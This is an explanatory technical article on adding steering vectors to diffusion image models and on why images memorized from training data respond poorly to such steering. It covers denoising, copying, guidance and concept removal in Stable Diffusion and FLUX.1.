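# Steering image generation by adding vectors inside diffusion models, and why memorized images resist it

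## How diffusion models make images, and when they copy

Adding a fixed list of numbers (a steering vector) to the values inside a diffusion model changes the image it generates, without retraining. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* that this works smoothly on newly composed images but poorly on images the model has memorized from its training data, which change either very little or abruptly.

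Diffusion models are a family of image generators that includes Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion, the openly available system used in most research on copying. Zhang and colleagues trace the difference between memorized and new images to the network's internal values. In their account, a memorized image strongly activates a few units, while activity for a new image is spread across many. Judging this account requires knowing what the network computes and why it would copy an image at all.

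### Noising, denoising and sampling

To train a diffusion model, developers take an image from the training set, add random noise to it, and adjust a neural network until it can recover the original. Write x for the clean image, treated as a long list of pixel values. The noisy version is

y = x + σε,

where ε is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise and σ, the noise level, sets how much of it goes in. At a small σ the picture looks grainy; at a large one nothing of it is visible. The network is the denoiser, D(y, σ). It takes the noisy image and outputs an estimate of the clean one, and training makes the squared difference between estimate and original as small as possible, averaged over images, noise draws and noise levels. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, describe these systems as "nothing more than image denoisers".

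Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The guess that minimizes expected squared error is their average, weighted by how likely each one is, so at high noise even an ideal denoiser returns a blurry image.

The denoiser also supplies the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable:

score = (D(y, σ) − y) / σ².

It points from the noisy image towards the denoised one. (Zhang and colleagues print it with the opposite sign, but their sampling equation subtracts it, so the two signs cancel and the procedure is the same.)

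Sampling, the making of a new image, starts from pure noise and works down through a schedule of noise levels. At each step the sampler runs the denoiser and moves the noisy image part of the way towards the estimate:

y′ = y + (1 − σ′/σ)(D(y, σ) − y),

where σ′ is the next, lower noise level. A step from σ = 10 to σ = 8 covers a fifth of the distance. The denoiser then runs again on the result, and its estimate sharpens as the noise falls. Fifty steps is a common number in research on Stable Diffusion.

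Stable Diffusion differs in that it works on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network expands into pixels at the end. Its denoising network also predicts the noise instead of the clean image, but this changes little, since subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling gives the estimate of the clean image.

A text prompt enters the denoiser as a further input. During training the developers leave the prompt out at random, so that one network learns to denoise both with text and without it. Classifier-free guidance uses both abilities. At every sampling step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt (the conditional pass) and once without (the unconditional pass), and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

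guided estimate = unconditional + g × (conditional − unconditional).

*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) uses a guidance scale g of 7.5, a common choice. If the unconditional pass puts a pixel at 0.5 and the conditional pass puts it at 0.6, the guided estimate is 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.25, well beyond both. Guidance makes pictures follow their prompts more closely, but it also amplifies whatever the prompt contributes, including a memorized picture, several times over.

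### What an activation is

A denoiser is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, transforms them using weights learned in training, and passes the result on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are called its activation, or representation.

Most diffusion models use one of two network designs. A U-Net, the design in Stable Diffusion v1.4, shrinks the image through a series of layers to a coarse grid and then expands it again. An activation in a U-Net is a stack of grids, called channels, each holding one number per location. A diffusion transformer cuts the image into patches and passes a list of numbers for each patch through a long series of similar blocks. In both designs, an activation depends on the noisy image, the noise level and the prompt, so the same layer gives different values at every sampling step and in each of the two guidance passes. Steering adds a vector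 to a layer's activation, which changes the estimate that the later layers compute.

### Why a perfect fit to the training objective copies

Training never shows the network all possible images, only a finite set x₁, …, xₙ. For that set the denoiser with the lowest possible training error has an exact formula. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, write it as a weighted average of the training images:

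D*(y, σ) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,

wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

The weights add up to 1. Training images closer to the noisy input get more weight, and σ determines how much more.

For example, suppose the training set has two "images" that are single numbers, −1 and +1, and the noisy value is 0.5. At a noise level of 5, the distances to the two points are small compared with the noise, so their weights are 0.49 and 0.51, and the estimate is 0.02, close to the midpoint. At a noise level of 0.3, +1 has a weight of 0.99998, and the estimate is almost +1. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) derive that, for any training set, the estimate approaches the mean of all the training images at very high noise and the single nearest training image at very low noise.

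Sampling with this denoiser can be followed by hand. Start at 5 and halve the noise level at each step:

| Noise level σ | Current value y | Weight on +1 | Estimate D*(y, σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 2.60 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 1.25 | 1.50 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 0.625 | 1.12 | 0.997 | 0.99 |
| 0.3125 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Further halvings bring the value to 1. A start at −5 ends at −1 in the same way, and every other start except exactly zero ends at one of these two values. The process therefore can't produce a value such as 0.4, even if that would be a plausible new data point. More training images add more endpoints, but every endpoint is still a training image, so a model that fits the training objective perfectly only reproduces its training set.

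### Why trained models mostly compose new images

Trained networks do not fit their training data perfectly, and their ability to make new images depends on this imperfection. Kaiser and Kollmann model it by blurring each training point with a small random error of size δ. In the two-point example, with δ and σ both at 0.3, the input 0.5 yields an estimate of about 0.75 instead of 1, because the noisy input makes up half of the estimate. With only two points, the result is a blurred copy of a training point. Where training points lie close together, the blurs overlap, and the denoiser guides samples towards the whole region the data occupy. In trained networks, they found that the gap between performance on training images and on unseen ones widened with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets.

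Dataset size alone can determine whether a diffusion model copies its training images. Dodson and colleagues trained one model on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, and another on 1,000 of them. They sampled 256 images from each model and found no copies from the first, while 92.2% of the second model's images were copies. They then swapped the two denoisers over part of the noise schedule. Using the 50,000-image denoiser only at middle noise levels (σ between 0.14 and 8.4) cut the second model's share of copies from 92.2% to zero, and the opposite swap raised the first model's share from zero to 92.2%. Swaps at high or low noise levels changed almost nothing. In this experiment, then, copying depended on the denoiser used at middle noise levels, after the first rough estimates and before the final cleanup.

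Training time matters as much. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained models of about half a billion parameters on between 2,048 and 16,384 images and tracked them throughout training. Each model at first improved on both its training images and unseen ones. Copying began later, after a training time roughly proportional to the size of the training set. By the end of training, the copy rate ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones. The model trained on 16,384 images produced no copies when stopped at the onset of copying. In a second experiment, they trained two models on 2,048 celebrity faces each, with no images in common. Before copying began, the two models turned the same starting noise into nearly identical pictures, which is hard to explain unless both had learned something about faces in general.

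If the proportionality holds at scale, a model with hundreds of millions of training images should finish training long before it copies a typical one. Stable Diffusion still copies some images, and the best-supported explanation is that they are repeated in the training set. Repetition would matter because the formula gives an image that appears 100 times 100 times the weight. In the two-point example, if +1 appears 100 times and −1 once, the estimate for a noisy value of 0 at a noise level of 5 is 0.98 instead of 0. The repeated image therefore dominates the estimate while the input is still almost pure noise.

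Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each. They found 94 training images reproduced almost pixel for pixel, and judged another 13 to be copies by eye. Most of these had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, but the search covered only heavily duplicated images, so experiments that add duplicates on purpose are better evidence that duplication causes copying. Zhang and colleagues duplicated part of CIFAR-10 before training, and their model copied the duplicated part while generalizing on the rest. *Broken Memories* (2026) uses a version of Stable Diffusion v1.4 whose memorized images are known in advance, because other researchers had fine-tuned it on 200 images repeated 200 times each, mixed with 120,000 distinct ones.

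Repetition in the training data is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a model to copy an image. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, notes that models never reproduce many heavily duplicated images, and that exact copies tended to come from groups of duplicates that shared a caption as well as a picture. Nasr and colleagues got Imagen to reproduce 3 of the 500 most unusual images in its training set, each of which appeared there once. They tried the same method on Stable Diffusion with 10,000 unusual images and extracted none, a difference they attribute to Imagen's larger capacity, longer training and smaller dataset.

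### What counts as a copy, and who decides

Here, a memorized image is an output that nearly reproduces one training image, while a generalized image fits the training distribution without copying any one training image. This definition of memorization is narrower than the everyday one. When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced an entirely recognizable one that was far from every training image, and they did not count it as memorized.

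In *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out another sign of copying: a memorized prompt tends to produce the same image whatever the starting noise, whereas an ordinary prompt produces different ones. This suggests a rival explanation for why memorized images resist steering. The sampling path may enter a region of noisy states (a memorization basin) where a modest push can't stop it from ending at the copy.

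Webster sorted copies into three kinds. A matching verbatim reproduces the training image that belongs to the prompt. A retrieval verbatim reproduces some other training image, found by searching the dataset. A template verbatim reproduces most of a training image but varies a fixed region, such as the colour of the carpet in a shop's product photograph. Templates come from families of near-identical pictures that ordinary duplicate removal misses. Stable Diffusion 2 still produced them, even though its developers removed duplicates before training. Webster's first count lists 21 template copies and 4 exact ones for version 2, against 45 and 71 for version 1, although the accompanying text says version 2 yielded no exact copies. The distinction matters somewhat for steering because a template copy already contains a region that the model has learned to vary.

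To label copies at scale, researchers mostly use SSCD, a network trained to recognize copied pictures even after changes such as a colour shift. It turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists is the score. The threshold for calling an image memorized varies between papers. Wen and colleagues describe their memorized set as scoring above 0.7. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, use 0.5, but *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (2024) warns that scores above 0.5 include false positives. For their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, Zhang and colleagues label an image memorized above 0.9 and generalized below 0.5. This excludes the uncertain cases in between, so the two groups are easier to tell apart than they would be in a random sample of outputs.

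Dodson et al. and Favero et al. use a different test, which counts an output as a copy if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. This works on collections without duplicates, but it would miss copies of a duplicated image because the two nearest training images would be the same picture.

Most work on memorization in Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses a list of 500 prompts that Webster released. Kim, Kim and Lee count 86 labeled as matching verbatims, 30 as retrieval verbatims and 229 as template verbatims; the other 155 have no verbatim label. For version 2, researchers use a list of 219 prompts, nearly all of them templates. Some of the original images are no longer online, and *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (2024) could obtain them for only 454 of the v1.4 prompts and 202 of the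 version 2 prompts. According to Kim and No, no one has systematically examined newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX in this way.

The evidence does not show that all 500 prompts are memorized, though many studies treat them that way. Kim, Kim and Lee generated 20 images for each of the 446 prompts whose training picture they could find, and only 135 prompts produced any image that scored above 0.7 against that picture. The count is low partly because the method compares each output only with the prompt's own picture and so misses retrieval copies. Kim and No found by inspection that some prompts give a copy only from certain starting noise, and others give badly degraded images. They kept the 86 matching prompts and added 372 from a larger list of 3,000, requiring each added prompt to score at least 0.5 on all ten starting seeds. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion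 Models* (2026) likewise counts a prompt as a positive case only when its measured SSCD exceeds 0.5, regardless of its old label.

For Stable Diffusion, Zhang and colleagues followed Wen and colleagues in taking their memorization detection examples from the published prompts. They applied their strict SSCD cut-offs only to the other two models, so their memorized group for Stable Diffusion may contain templates and some images that are not copies.

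## Building and adding a steering vector

To steer a diffusion model, a researcher interrupts the denoiser partway through its layers, adds a vector to the activation and lets the remaining layers continue. Write h for the layers up to that point and g for the layers after it. An ordinary run computes g(h(y)), where y is the noisy image. (The noise level and the prompt enter too, but the notation leaves them out.) A steered run computes

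steered estimate = g(h(y) + a v),

where v is the steering vector and the number a is the steering strength. The sampler then takes its step with the steered estimate. At a = 0 the image comes out as usual, and a negative a moves it away from the concept.

In a U-Net, skip connections carry the output of early layers directly to late ones, so g also receives values that the vector has not changed.

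### A three-channel example

Suppose the chosen layer has three channels, the activation at one location is (5, 1, 2), and the steering vector for "watercolour" is (0, 2, −1). Suppose also that the later layers brighten a certain pixel by 0.1 for each unit the second channel is above 2.

| Strength a | Activation h + a v | Change in the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (5, −1, 3) | 0 |
| 0 | (5, 1, 2) | 0 |
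| 0.5 | (5, 2, 1.5) | 0 |
| 1 | (5, 3, 1) | 0.1 |
| 2 | (5, 5, 0) | 0.3 |

The activation moves in a straight line, in proportion to a, but the pixel does not change until a passes 0.5. The later layers and the activation's starting point therefore determine whether an image changes smoothly or abruptly.

A real layer has hundreds of channels and many locations. Zhang and colleagues average over locations as well as images, so their vector has one number per channel, and they add the same vector at every location. This can push an image toward a painterly texture, but not toward having a tree on the left. Other researchers keep a separate number for each channel and location.

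### Computing the vector

The simplest choice for v is a plain mean: record the activations of many images that show the concept and average them. Zhang and colleagues do this. A mean-difference vector also requires images without the concept, whose average it subtracts. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, write it as an average over n pairs,

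v = (1/n) Σ (qᵢ⁺ − qᵢ⁻),

where qᵢ⁺ is the activation of an image with the attribute and qᵢ⁻ that of an image without it.

Writing m₊ and m₋ for the two averages shows how the choices differ:

m₊ = m₋ + (m₊ − m₋).

The plain mean is the mean difference plus the average of the other images, which captures what images have in common. In the example, suppose watercolours average (6, 3, 1) and other images average (6, 1, 2), which gives the difference of (0, 2, −1) used above. Adding the plain mean, (6, 3, 1), once takes the activation from (5, 1, 2) to (11, 4, 3). The first channel more than doubles, although it has nothing to do with watercolour, and the third rises, although watercolours have less of it than other images do. At higher strengths, the shared part could push the activation outside the range that the later layers were trained on. Zhang and colleagues still get smooth style changes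 on generalized images with a plain mean, so the shared part does not ruin the method. But when one of their edits fails, the shared part is a possible cause, and using a mean difference would have removed it.

A third source of vectors is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each channel by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) trains probes to recognize an attribute from activations, then uses the weights, scaled to length 1, as the steering vector.

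Probe weights can point in quite a different direction from the mean difference. For two groups with Gaussian distributions and the same covariance matrix Σ, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, derive that the best separating direction is proportional to

(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹ (m₊ − m₋),

where m₊ and m₋ are the group means before noising and I is the identity matrix. If the channels vary independently, this divides each channel's difference by its variance plus that of the noise. Take two channels that each differ by 2 between the groups, with variances of 1 and 100. The mean difference is (2, 2). Without noise the separating direction is (2, 0.02), which all but ignores the second channel because it varies too much to be a reliable sign of the concept. At a noise level of 10 the two weights are in a ratio of about 2 to 1. The derivation strictly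 concerns noisy data, and Wang and colleagues carry it over to activations as an approximation. It suggests why a vector computed at one noise level might suit nearby levels and fit distant ones badly.

A vector that separates a concept well may not steer it well, because a probe identifies the channels that best reveal the concept, and the network may use different channels to produce it.

### Origins in the U-Net bottleneck

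Steering of this kind began at the bottleneck of the U-Net, the coarsest grid in the middle of the network. *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2023) introduced the name h-space for the bottleneck's activations over all sampling steps. Haas and colleagues list the properties that made h-space attractive: a direction has the same kind of effect on different images, its length controls the strength of the effect, and adding two directions changes both attributes.

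The original method used a small network to predict the shift from the current activation, instead of using a fixed average, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*. Kwon, Jeong and Uh trained that network with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They edited images in the early part of sampling and added fresh noise near the end to improve quality.

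They also edited only one part of the sampler's update rule. The sampling step can be rewritten as

y′ = D + (σ′/σ)(y − D),

where D is the denoiser's estimate. The first term is the estimated clean image and the second is what remains of the noise. Suppose steering changes the estimate by e. Putting the steered estimate into both terms moves the next noisy image by (1 − σ′/σ)e. Kwon, Jeong and Uh put it only into the first, which moves the next noisy image by the full e. On a step from σ = 10 to σ = 8, that is five times as far, and with finer steps the ratio grows. The price is a second run of the denoiser at every step, because the rule needs both estimates. Haas and colleagues confirmed that the one-sided rule amplifies edits, but found that editing works without it and used the steered estimate in both terms.

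They studied a model of celebrity faces whose bottleneck has 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. Swapping the bottleneck activations of two samples swapped attributes such as gender but left the backgrounds in place, so h-space holds much of an image's content but not all of it. To build mean-difference vectors, they scored generated faces with a classifier and used the highest- and lowest-scoring faces as the two groups. A direction for smiling stabilized after a few labelled examples, while the same formula applied to the starting noise needed more than 200 examples.

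These vectors picked up correlations in the data. Haas and colleagues edited 100 faces at a time, repeated this ten times, and measured the change in several attributes with CLIP. Their glasses vector changed the score for glasses by 0.32, but age by 0.68 and gender by 0.66. To separate two vectors, they subtracted from the first its projection onto the second:

v₁ − (v₁·v₂ / ‖v₂‖²) v₂.

After this projection removed the other attributes, the glasses vector changed glasses by 0.38, age by 0.13 and gender by 0.07, but its effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36. Making the vectors perpendicular evidently does not make their effects on the image independent.

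Haas and colleagues also found directions without labels. The principal components of the activations, the directions along which they vary most, corresponded to pose, gender and age. Random directions of the same length did little at small strengths and degraded the image at large ones. The researchers also computed, for a single face, which small changes to the bottleneck most alter the denoiser's output. Some of these directions closed the eyes or raised the eyebrows, and they had similar effects on other faces. All of these methods worked best on aligned faces, and models trained on churches and bedrooms gave less interpretable directions.

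Researchers still use h-space. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) builds on the one-sided update rule, and *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses the bottleneck to guide Stable Diffusion-type models towards an artist's style. The latter paper found that activations for different artists form separate clusters at each noise level examined.

### Which guidance pass to steer

With classifier-free guidance, the vector can go into the conditional pass, the unconditional pass or both. Write w for the guidance scale, since g now stands for the later layers. The guided estimate then rearranges to

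w × conditional + (1 − w) × unconditional.

Guidance multiplies a change in the conditional estimate by w and a change in the unconditional estimate by 1 − w. At w = 7.5, raising a pixel by 0.01 in the conditional pass raises it by 0.075 in the guided estimate. The same change in the unconditional pass lowers it by 0.065, so steering that pass alone pushes the image away from the concept. If both passes raise the pixel by 0.01, it also rises by 0.01 in the guided estimate. In practice the two changes differ somewhat because the later layers also depend on the prompt.

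Zaleska and colleagues steer only the conditional pass, and so do Zhang and colleagues, who use a guidance scale of 3.5. At that scale, a given change in the conditional estimate has less than half the effect it would have at 7.5, so steering strengths from papers with different guidance scales are not directly comparable.

Wang and colleagues avoid this dependence in an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They run the conditional pass a second time with steering and add the difference as a separate term:

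unconditional + 7.5 × (conditional − unconditional) + 4 × (steered − conditional).

The multiplier 4 then sets the strength of the steering without affecting how closely the image follows the prompt.

### Other ways to control a diffusion model

Changing the prompt is the obvious alternative to steering. It alters the text that the network receives and everything computed from it, while steering leaves the text alone. The two methods do not produce identical activations even when the pictures match. Zaleska and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish images that showed a given kind of person when the prompt was only "a photo of a person" from images whose prompt asked for that kind of person. On new examples, accuracy was 62% for men, 89% for younger people and 57% for sad people, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers take this as evidence that the network makes unprompted choices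 by a different mechanism. The results don't establish this, since an extra word in the prompt could leave a trace in the activations without any difference in mechanism.

Gradient guidance uses a separate classifier. At each step it asks in which direction the noisy image y should move to make the concept c more probable, and shifts the estimate that way:

new estimate = D(y, σ) + k σ² ∇ log p(c | y),

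where k sets the strength. Computing the gradient means working backwards through the classifier at every step, and in many versions through the denoiser too. Steering needs only forward runs once the vector exists. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 16 small images took 6.2 seconds with their method and 101.7 seconds with TFG, a recent form of gradient guidance.

Attention-map editing changes an attention layer's map, the set of weights that determines how much each image location draws on each word of the prompt (cross-attention) or on other locations (self-attention). Prompt-to-Prompt, a method by Hertz and colleagues, edits images through the cross-attention maps. A steering vector added after an attention layer changes the layer's output but not its map.

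A steering vector works only while somebody applies it, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effect persists in every copy of the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can use a steering vector to suppress unwanted content, but a user who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

### Classes that the model has no input for

Wang and colleagues steered unconditional models, which accept neither a prompt nor a class label, towards classes defined by labelled examples. For CIFAR-10, they added a little noise to 1,000 training images per class and recorded the activations at an 8 × 8 layer just before the bottleneck. They then fitted a direction that separates each class from the rest, repeatedly reweighting the activation space towards whatever improved the separation. During sampling, they added this direction to the activations, scaled to the size of the current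 activation, and amplified the resulting change in the model's estimate, much as guidance does.

This recipe lacks usable data at high noise, because activations from heavily noised training images contain little information about the class. Wang and colleagues instead add a correction to the estimated image, a method they call noise alignment. They compute the ideal denoiser for a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the target class, do the same for the whole dataset, and add a multiple of the difference between the two outputs. At very high noise each denoiser returns roughly its mean image, so the correction is roughly a multiple of the class's mean image minus the dataset's.

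An independent classifier recognized 96.6% of the CIFAR-10 images steered by the new method as the intended class, compared with 77.1% for TFG and 86.0% for guidance by a classifier trained on noisy images. On four ImageNet classes, the new method scored 75.8% and TFG 59.8%. Both did badly on four bird species, three of them absent from the model's training classes, with the new method at 14.1% and TFG at 2.2%. The new method uses labelled examples of each class, whereas TFG works with a ready-made classifier, so the gap reflects extra information as well as a better technique.

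Most of the gain came from steering the activations, which gave 94.8% on CIFAR-10 without noise alignment. Noise alignment alone, at the same setting, gave 62% and much worse images.

The fitted direction also beat a mean difference in a test on one class, the kuvasz, a large white dog. The mean difference produced a recognizable kuvasz in 6.2% of images, many of them showing dogs standing in the same profile, while the fitted direction produced one in 30.5%. The kuvasz was the hardest of the four ImageNet classes for the method, so this test is weak evidence of how a mean difference would do on an easy class.

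Steering can also change properties that captions rarely mention. Wang and colleagues computed a depth-of-field vector from about 600 photographs with blurred backgrounds and 600 with sharp ones, then applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Across 100 images, measured background sharpness fell by 27.6%, and the subject often remained recognizable.

### Choices that the prompt leaves open

A prompt such as "a photo of a person" doesn't specify gender, age or race, but the image has to show them. Zaleska and colleagues looked for the layers where these choices are easiest to read. They generated images from the general prompt, recorded the activations, labelled the images with a classifier, and trained a probe for each layer and sampling step. Probes were generally more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers. The researchers reason that the prompt has no word for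 these attributes that cross-attention could use, so the choice must come from the starting noise, and self-attention spreads it across the image until hair, face and clothing are consistent.

The steering results fit this explanation. Zaleska and colleagues measured bias in Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the distance between the groups' shares of the images and equal shares. For gender, the unsteered model scored 0.564, equivalent to a split of about 90 to 10. Steering after cross-attention lowered the score to 0.365, and steering after self-attention in the same blocks lowered it to 0.085, roughly a 56 to 44 split. Steering after self-attention also gave lower scores than steering after cross-attention for age (0.273 versus 0.612) and race (0.298 versus 0.428).

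The vector pushes every image in a batch towards the same group. Choosing the direction at random for each batch balances the groups across batches.

In the main comparison, Zaleska and colleagues' steering cut the gender score to 0.087, the age score from 0.752 to 0.133 and the race score from 0.558 to 0.266. For each attribute, two of the other methods they compared scored lower, although they describe their results as better than those of existing methods. DiffLens, which steers the bottleneck through features found by a second network, reached 0.046 on gender and 0.049 on age. The advantage of Zaleska and colleagues' method is that its images matched their prompts better than those of the other steering methods.

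### Removing concepts from FLUX.1

Most of the experiments so far use U-Nets. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. The model's first 19 blocks keep two streams of activations, one for the image and one for the words of the prompt, which exchange information through attention. *SHIFT* steers the text stream and a single summary of the prompt that reaches every block.

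Within the text stream, they add the vector to a block's output, which is the block's input X plus an update R. Let X⁺ and R⁺ be the values for a prompt with the concept, and X⁻ and R⁻ the values for the same prompt without it. Adding R⁺ − R⁻ to the update gives an output of X⁻ + R⁺, which still lacks X⁺ − X⁻, the difference built up by earlier blocks. Adding the difference between the two outputs gives exactly X⁺ + R⁺. In practice the vector is an average over pairs of prompts, so the result only approximates X⁺ + R⁺. When they removed the cartoon dog Snoopy, steering the block's output worked about as well as steering its attention result and disturbed most other subjects less.

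Konovalova and colleagues write pairs of prompts, such as "a girl on a beach" and the same words followed by "nudity", run both from the same starting noise, and average the differences in activations separately for each word position to get the vector. They used 135 pairs for nudity and 20 for an object. To remove a concept, they subtract the vector, then rescale each word's activation to its original length so that only its direction changes. A gate scales the strength of the subtraction by how closely the prompt resembles the concept, and a small classifier raises that strength if the concept is still present in the activations. The classifier needs training, so they do not call the complete method training-free, although computing the vector requires only recording and averaging activations.

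The test of nudity removal used 4,703 prompts written to provoke inappropriate images. A detector found 612 exposed body parts in the output of FLUX.1 [schnell], the fast four-step version, and 105 after steering. The best competing method, which fine-tunes the model, left 342. Feet, armpits, bellies and buttocks made up 412 of the original detections and 71 of the 105 left after steering. Detections of breasts and genitals fell from 200 to 34, so the improvement was not limited to the milder categories.

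Images generated from 5,000 ordinary captions show the side effects of steering. FID measures how much these images as a group differ from real photographs, so a lower score is better. A separate score measures how well the images match their prompts and should be high.

| Steering | Detections | FID | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 612 | 31.63 | 31.59 |
| With gate, strength 250 | 105 | 31.91 | 31.50 |
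| No gate, strength 25 | 112 | 32.16 | 31.42 |
| No gate, strength 30 | 85 | 32.3 | 31.18 |
| No gate, strength 35 | 52 | 32.5 | 30.84 |

Steering strengths with and without the gate are on different scales because the gate multiplies the nominal strength by a small number. Without the gate, each further reduction in detections brings some loss of image quality and prompt match. The gate avoids much of this loss by barely affecting unrelated prompts.

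Averages over thousands of images don't show how much a single picture can change. Konovalova and colleagues also steered images to remove glasses, hats and smiles, and compared each result with the unsteered image. Raising the strength from 10 to 30 reduced the share of images that still had the object from 79.5% to 49.1%, but it also almost doubled the measured difference in the rest of the image, from 0.273 to 0.535.

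One vector per block, computed at the first sampling step, worked for every step. In the Snoopy test, the match between the images and the word "Snoopy" fell from 28.0 to 18.7, whether each block used this single vector or a separate one for every step. Konovalova and colleagues take this to mean that the concept's direction is stable over time. But in their own measurements the direction drifts, most of all in the last two of the four steps. Steering has hardly any effect in those two steps, which may be why a single vector is enough.

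Vectors from one version of the model also work on another. On FLUX.1 [dev], which takes 28 steps, steering cut detections from 605 to 152 with the model's own vectors and to 156 with vectors from [schnell].

### Layers and sampling steps

Steering sometimes works better outside the bottleneck. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues reached 97.9% accuracy by steering the last layer before the bottleneck, 95.4% at a layer after it, and 47.4% at the bottleneck. They suggest that the bottleneck's 4 × 4 grid leaves too little spatial detail, and that skip connections dilute the edit with unedited values. For faces, where the grid is 8 × 8, they steered successfully at the bottleneck, as Haas and colleagues had.

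Steering more layers makes an edit stronger but preserves less of the original image. Zaleska and colleagues gave SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion, the prompt "a photo of the USA president" and steered 100 images towards Barack Obama. Steering all 70 self-attention layers succeeded in 91% of images but changed them heavily, with a similarity to the originals of 0.779. Steering only the 20 layers with the most accurate probes succeeded in 83%, with a similarity of 0.893. Steering 20 random layers preserved the images best, with a similarity of 0.932, but succeeded in only 51%. Probe accuracy therefore helps predict where steering will work, even though a probe measures only what can be read from a layer.

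The experiments seem to give conflicting results on when to steer during sampling. Wang and colleagues, who steered only activations, reached 90.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they steered the second half of sampling and 24.2% when they steered the first half. In FLUX.1 [schnell], steering the first two of four steps removed Snoopy almost as well as steering all four, while steering the last two worked no better than changing the prompt summary alone.

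The most likely reason is that the vectors act on different activations. Konovalova and colleagues cite measurements by Mazur and colleagues showing that the text stream's share of influence on FLUX.1 [schnell]'s output falls from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. A vector in that stream therefore has to act early. Wang and colleagues' vector acts on image activations and comes from lightly noised pictures, which resemble the later part of sampling. Zhang and colleagues also steer image activations in the second half of sampling, and the CIFAR-10 result suggests that starting this late doesn't necessarily weaken an edit on an ordinary image.

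## Where training-free steering falls short on ordinary images

Steering can fail on images the model has not memorized. Some ordinary images barely change as the steering strength rises, and others stay the same until the strength reaches a certain level and then change all at once. Zhang and colleagues report the same behaviour for memorized images, so a failed edit is evidence about memorization only if ordinary images respond better to the same steering.

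### Concepts that do not follow a straight line

Adding a multiple of a fixed vector moves an activation along a straight line, so it produces the intermediate stages of a concept only if they lie on that line. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) tested this in FLUX.1 in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They wrote five ordered levels for each of ten concepts, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily for hair. They generated all five from the same starting noise, changing only the words for the level, and recorded what the last of the 19 two-stream blocks added to the image activations. They then drew a line from the average of the first level to the average of the last and measured how far the middle levels were from it.

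On their scale, a level scores 0 if it lies on the line and 1 if its direction is perpendicular to the line. Every middle level scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7. Butt and colleagues take 0.7 to mean that at most 30% of the movement towards a level follows the line. However, the score's name, residual norm, suggests that it is a ratio of lengths. If so, their reading overstates the bend, because by Pythagoras √(1 − 0.7²), or about 71% of the length, still follows the line. Some of the deviation may also come from the wording, since "middle-aged" and "elderly" could each affect the activations in ways unrelated to age.

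Suppose the activations for three levels of an attribute are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). The vector from the first level to the last is (2, 4), and adding half of it to the first level gives (1, 2) instead of (1, 1). To pass through the middle level, steering has to add (1, 1) and then (1, 3), so the right vector depends on the image's current level.

KANSteer, the method that Butt and colleagues propose, learns such a curve from all five levels. One small network gives the current activation a position z on the curve, and another, γ, turns a position into a point in activation space. The steering vector is

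γ(z + a) − γ(z),

which reduces to a fixed vector times a when the curve is straight. Because KANSteer has to fit two networks for each concept, it is not training-free.

To compare KANSteer with a fixed vector, Butt and colleagues chose the best strength for each method at each level and generated images from 600 new starting noises per level. Their main measure, directional CLIP, uses CLIP, which turns images and text into lists of numbers. It is the cosine of the angle between the change from the unsteered image to the steered one and the change from the text for the first level to the text for the target level. A score of 1 means the image changed in the same direction as the text, and 0 means the changes were unrelated. They also used FID to compare the steered images with images made by prompting for each level directly.

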